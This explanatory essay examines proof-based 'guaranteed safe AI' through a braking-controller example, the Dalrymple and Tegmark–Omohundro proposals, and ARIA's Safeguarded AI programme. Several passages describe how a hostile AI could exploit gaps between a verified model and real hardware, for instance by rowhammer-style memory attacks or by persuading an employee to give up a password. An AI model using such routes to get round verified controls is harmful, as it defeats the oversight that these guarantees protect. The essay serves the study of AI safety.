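The proof for the braking controller assumes that full braking slows the car by 8 m/s². On a wet road, it might slow the car by only 5 m/s². A car that starts braking at 20 m/s then needs 20²/(2·5) = 40 m to stop. If it starts braking 25 m from the line, it reaches the line at √(20² − 2·5·25) ≈ 12.2 m/s, or about 44 km/h, and hits the obstacle.

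Every step of the proof is correct. The theorem has the form "if the brakes provide 8 m/s², the car stops before the line". On the wet road the condition about the brakes is false, so the theorem implies nothing about what the car will do. Checking the proof with another kernel or verifying the compiler wouldn't help. Somebody has to measure brakes and roads to find out whether the car behaves as the proof assumes.

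### Guaranteed safe AI

The same gap is much wider in proposals to prove things about powerful AI systems, whose effects are harder to describe than those of brakes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the general plan. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate of such a limit that converges as the verifier does more computation.

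Their definition asks a lot of the world model. It should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification and, where possible, allow for more than can really happen. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data and the code | None | No quantitative guarantee |
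| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Automated attacks that use only inputs and outputs |
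| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
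| 9 | – | – | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A model is a sound abstraction if everything that can happen in reality can also happen in the model. For example, a model in which a car always brakes at 8 m/s² is not sound for a wet road, where braking is weaker, but a model that allows any deceleration from 5 to 8 m/s² is.

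The braking shield has a specification at level 3 and a proof at level 10. Its world model is harder to grade. Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers build by hand at level 4 or 5, but level 3 seems fairer here because the figure of 8 m/s² is a measurement that other engineers can review, and nobody has derived it from the laws of physics. A high grade for one component doesn't make up for a low grade for another, since the car on the wet road crashes even though its verifier has the top grade.

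### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro go further, arguing that building systems to meet provable requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI). They expect AGI eventually to surpass the best humans at tasks such as hacking and proving theorems. Under their plan, programs would carry proofs of their own safety, and chips would run only programs whose proofs they had checked. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety to operate, so the attack could fail at any stage.

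The first of their two arguments for this is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. That is true in mathematics, but it applies to the world only through a model. The braking car crossed the line at 44 km/h despite a proof that it couldn't cross at all. A hostile AI would look for such differences between the model and the machine. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. One known technique reads a row of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change, which is normally assumed impossible in a proof about the program.

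They also argue that without a proof of safety, a malicious AGI will very likely exploit a system's weaknesses. This is a good reason to want proofs, because random tests can miss a flaw that a determined attacker finds. But it doesn't make proof the only path to safety. A system can be safe without anyone having proved it, and a proof about a doubtful model may be worth less than thorough tests of the real machine. If "guarantee" simply means "proof", it is true by definition that only proof can guarantee safety, but that doesn't help anyone choose between safety measures.

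### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

Andrew Dickson argues that we can't get strong guarantees about the physical world, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Builders can avoid the limits of Rice's theorem by designing a system so that it can be proved correct, but this doesn't work for systems nobody designed, such as the weather or the human body.

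One reply is that the basic rules are known. Dalrymple and colleagues consider today's best physical theories completely accurate within certain domains, and a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. Builders could then layer models, describing fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. They name the immense amount of computation this would take as a main difficulty.

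Engineers usually connect these layers by measurement. Test drivers measure a tyre's grip on wet asphalt rather than calculating it from the behaviour of electrons, and the result holds for that tyre, surface and depth of water. Even with a perfect theory of friction, predicting the grip would require knowing how deep the water is 25 m ahead. Dickson is therefore right about exact predictions, but a guarantee often needs only a limit, such as "the brakes provide at least 5 m/s²".

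Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that such reliability would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. A model that is good enough for an attack may be far too incomplete for a proof of safety. A burglar needs to understand only one window and can change plans along the way, while a guarantee that nobody can break in has to cover every window and door.

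Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The figure b = 8 appears in the braking theorem, where a reviewer can question whether it holds on wet roads. A thousand successful tests on a dry track depend on the same assumption, but nobody has to write it down. This is an advantage of proof, although it doesn't make the assumption true.

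### Conservative models and their cost

The simplest way to repair the braking controller is to assume the worst road. If the brakes provide at least 5 m/s², the invariant becomes d ≥ v²/10, and stronger braking only adds to the margin. At 20 m/s the car now needs 40 m to stop instead of 25 m, and it may accelerate only if it has at least 42.8 m, up from 27.5 m.

Ice might reduce braking to 1 m/s², which makes the stopping distance 200 m. Suppose the car's sensors can see 60 m ahead. Ignoring the 0.1-second delay, these are the highest speeds from which it can always stop within that distance:

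| Assumed braking | Road | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | Dry | 31 m/s (112 km/h) |
| 5 m/s² | Wet | 24 m/s (88 km/h) |
| 1 m/s² | Icy | 11 m/s (39 km/h) |

A single proof that covers all three roads would hold the car to 39 km/h on a dry motorway in July.

People's behaviour is harder to allow for than ice. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of it can be both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest listing everything a person might do and proving safety for all of it, without assigning probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian standing 1 m from the car's path might step out at 3 m/s. If the car has to be stationary before the pedestrian reaches its path, it has a third of a second to stop. Even on a dry road with no delay in braking, it can't be travelling faster than 2.7 m/s (under 10 km/h). Human drivers pass pedestrians much faster because they assume that people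 on the pavement will usually stay there. A useful car has to make a similar assumption, so the proof doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out.

Bridges are a more encouraging precedent. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theoretical understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers achieved this with imperfect models and generous safety margins. But they can usually make a bridge safer by adding steel, whereas extra margin makes a car slower. A hostile AI would also search for a system's weakest point, unlike the wind loads on a bridge.

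The design itself can also reduce a system's capability. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify easily. They call this view controversial. A program that replaces a network can lose half the network's performance, as the robot-hand results showed. A shield loses less, but it can't recover performance that the world model rules out. For example, if the model allows for ice everywhere, even an expert network has to drive slowly.

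### Putting a probability on the model

A builder who finds the worst case too restrictive can accept a small chance that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification with probability at least:

```
(1 − ε)^n
```

The braking controller takes 36,000 readings an hour. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 96.5 percent chance of an hour without a violation. If ε is one in a billion, the guaranteed chance is 99.996 percent for an hour but about 70 percent for 10,000 hours. These are lower limits, and the real car may do much better, because a wet road causes a crash only when the car needs its full braking.

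Finding ε is difficult. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is below one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion independent readings without a single error in the model. At ten readings a second, that takes 83,000 hours of driving. The readings aren't independent either, because an hour on one dry road provides 36,000 readings but hardly more evidence about rain than the first reading alone. So the probability attached to a proof about the physical world comes largely from testing and has the usual limitations of testing. The proof still helps because testers can concentrate on a few assumptions instead of every way the whole car could fail.

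### Monitoring the assumptions

The car could instead check its assumptions as it drives. Dalrymple and colleagues include monitors that do this in their design for an automated vehicle. When an assumption is about to fail, a backup system takes over. It has a smaller specification, such as stopping safely, and relies on weaker assumptions. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also proposes checking whether incoming observations agree with the mathematical model.

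The check has to happen while the car can still stop in time. Suppose the monitor compares the car's speed with the model's prediction. The car starts to brake at 20 m/s with 25 m left to stop, and one period later it is moving at 19.5 m/s instead of the predicted 19.2 m/s. The monitor correctly detects the wet road, but the car now needs 38 m to stop and has only 23 m, because it was already 15 m short when it began to brake.

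A rain sensor gives earlier warning, but switching models can itself be dangerous. At 20 m/s, the dry-road shield lets the car get as close as 25 m to the line, while the wet-road shield needs 40 m. If the sensor reports rain when the car is 30 m away, no command is safe. The builder therefore has to prove that the car can meet the wet-road rules before it reaches any stretch that might be wet. One way is to require the car to have slowed down enough by the end of the road known to be dry.

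A monitor also covers only what somebody thought to measure; a rain sensor, for example, doesn't detect gravel. Testing the brakes gently and often would catch some other causes of poor grip, but braking at 2 m/s² shows only that the road allows at least that much deceleration.

### Harm has no formula

Even a perfect model of the world would not settle which outcomes count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to identify a network's beliefs.

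A specification can also use a neural network to define a concept, which is level 4 in their scheme. The proof would then show, for example, that a car avoids everything its network classifies as a pedestrian, but the guarantee would not cover any person the network fails to recognise.

Learning the specification from human behaviour has a different problem, which is that the same behaviour can have several explanations. A driver who always brakes early may care about safety, the passengers' comfort or the cost of brake pads. All three explanations fit the recordings equally well, but they predict different behaviour when a child runs into the road. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even infinite data from most sources would not settle which explanation is right. A specification that is only roughly right may work in ordinary situations but fail when a capable system searches for the best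 way to satisfy it.

Ammann suggests limiting how much a system can raise the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. For software that manages a power grid, this could mean limiting the added risk of a blackout. This is more practical than defining every kind of harm, but someone still has to choose which outcomes to count. Doing nothing is also a poor standard in medicine, where it may mean leaving a patient untreated.

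Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend starting with tasks that avoid the problem, such as building a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. These are good choices because their rules are short and exact. However, a proof that the synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list doesn't show that an unlisted sequence is harmless, which biologists have to judge.

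Harm can be hard to specify even when everything is software. Suppose a program sends ordinary requests to another company's database, and one of them triggers an undiscovered fault. To prove that the program could never cause such damage, its builder would need an exact description of every system it might contact, including the unknown faults. It is much easier for the database's owner to prove that the database can withstand any request.

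### Checking the machines in use

The same proof can cover the software in a million cars, but a guarantee about stopping distance also depends on each car's brakes. Suppose new brakes can slow a car at 8 m/s², and wear reduces this by up to 0.1 m/s² a month. If a mechanic tests and restores them every six months, the builder can assume at least 7.4 m/s², and the stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 25 m to 27 m. The guarantee holds only until the next inspection is due. If a car misses its inspection, its owner no longer has a reason to rely on the guarantee, even though the software and proof are unchanged.

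Deliberate changes are harder to detect than wear. Ammann points out that a regulator who receives a proof needs evidence that it describes the machine in front of them and not another version. Tegmark and Omohundro would build the check into the hardware, so that a chip could run only approved programs. In some designs, tampering with a device would also erase the secret keys it needs to work.

A sensor that erases a machine's keys when someone opens the case would make cheating harder, but the proof would then also depend on a model of how people open cases. If an attacker finds a way in that the model leaves out, the proof stays valid but the keys aren't erased. People therefore still need to inspect the machines and test them by trying to break in, which costs more as the number of machines grows.

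### Keeping the proof inside the computer

Many of these difficulties are smaller if the proof covers only software. A processor's instructions have exact definitions and a program's inputs are numbers, so the world model can be almost complete. A proof about a pure calculation, such as sorting a list, needs no model of the outside world.

The record here is much better. Ammann cites DARPA's HACMS programme. Its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by hired experts on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. These attacks tested the world model, because the experts looked for whatever the proofs had left out. The agents' recent proofs about Signal's compiled code show that the method now works on a much larger scale.

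Companies are also trying to verify more of the stack. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how Harmonic uses its Aristotle system to verify both software and hardware. It also reports that the start-up SF-Tensor is defining PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's graphics processors, in Lean. That work could eventually close one of the gaps in TorchLean, which has to assume that the GPU code it calls is correct.

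Confining proof to software also changes its purpose. The original hope was to prove that an AI system behaves safely. Verified software mostly protects other things from attack, including attack by AI, which is a valuable but narrower goal. An AI system that persuades an employee to hand over a password can enter a verified computer even though everything proved about its software remains true.

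### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The British research agency ARIA has tested the larger ambition with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple launched it, and Ammann later succeeded him as director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would use a world model and a specification to check what the AI proposed. ARIA hoped that successful examples in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

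The machine-learning part ended first. ARIA (2025) planned to give a single organisation £18 million to run it, after up to five teams had shared £1 million to develop proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that he had come to think it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought many of the skills ARIA planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled the grant and moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

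ARIA announced on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it would not go ahead with a planned second round of projects on physical systems and would prioritise cybersecurity. The plan had relied partly on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme focuses on making society more resilient.

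Dalrymple also said that results come faster in information technology, which matters if AI is changing society sooner than expected. Neither reason is that physical models had failed, so the change of direction doesn't confirm Dickson's objection, but it means the programme will produce less evidence against it.

By autumn 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. More teams can apply at any time to build security software with machine-checked proofs, according to the programme's funding page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they produce. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a budget of £20 million for this call, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team. Paying for attacks is sensible because a successful one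 would reveal a false assumption that no proof checker could find.

SAILS, one of the earlier physical projects that ARIA features, deals with the supply of medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test them. This is useful groundwork, but ARIA's account doesn't describe a guarantee for a working supply chain. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early for a final judgement.

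### Learned components in real systems

The strongest evidence for guaranteed safe AI would be a trained network that has a proof and has worked for years in a real product. Aviation has taken steps in this direction. Researchers have proved many properties of the ACAS Xu networks, but those networks belonged to a prototype. Cofer (2023) describes how Collins Aerospace and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, together applied formal methods to a system that estimates how much longer a part will last. They wanted to know, for example, whether small changes in the input could cause large changes in the estimate.

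Both cases involve properties that engineers can write as inequalities, and the Collins work is a demonstration that does not report results from service. An estimate of remaining life also carries less risk than a braking command, because a mechanic can inspect the part before anyone relies on the estimate.

### What proponents expected

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI might soon prove properties of programs much faster and better than people could. This has largely come true for ordinary software. Dalrymple's programme was too cautious here, since it set aside £18 million for abilities that commercial models then acquired without its help.

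The forecasts that depended on other advances have done worse. Tegmark and Omohundro also expected interpretability to help turn networks into verifiable code, but this has so far worked only for small tasks. Their plan for hardware needs a global industry standard, and Ammann's judgement about gatekeepers suggests that such agreement is a long way off. Better theorem provers don't remove that obstacle, and they can't measure physical properties such as the grip of a wet road.

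The proponents' framework has held up better than their timetable. Because it separates the world model from the proof, a critic can say exactly where the wet-road guarantee fails.

### Questions for a judge

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends judging formal evidence by the soundness of the proofs, the quality of the tools and how well the verified model matches the finished system. It also recommends that reviewers be able to trace the assumptions and that the proofs cover the critical properties.

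For the braking controller, a judge could ask for a list of every physical number in the theorem. Beside each number should stand who measured it, under what conditions, what would detect a change, and whether the car could still stop after the detection. The entry for b = 8 would read "dry road", and the judge would know what to ask next. Other systems need different questions:

| Kind of system | What must be assumed | How a false assumption would show |
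|---|---|---|
| A program that only calculates, such as a sorting routine | The compiler, runtime and processor work correctly | Wrong results or crashes, which tests can often find |
| Encryption software | The same, and the model includes everything an attacker can do | Perhaps not at all, because an attacker can read secrets without leaving a trace |
| A trained network with a proved property | Its inputs stay inside the proved region and are accurate | Simple code can detect an input outside the region, but a wrong reading inside it looks normal |
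| A car with a braking shield | The brakes, sensors and obstacles behave as in the model | The car slows less than commanded, often too late to stop |
| An AI agent whose actions are checked against rules | The rules cover every harmful action, and the tools work as described | Damage or complaints after actions that broke no rule |
| A DNA synthesiser that rejects listed sequences | The list is complete, and nobody can bypass the check | Experts find a missing sequence or a way round the check, or someone misuses the product |
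| Software that manages a power grid within a stated risk | The probabilities are right, and people keep behaving as they did when the data were collected | Failures exceed the stated rate, which may take years to notice if they are rare |
| A chatbot that gives personal advice | The definition of harm matches human judgement, and the model predicts what people will do with the advice | People come to harm after following answers that met the specification |
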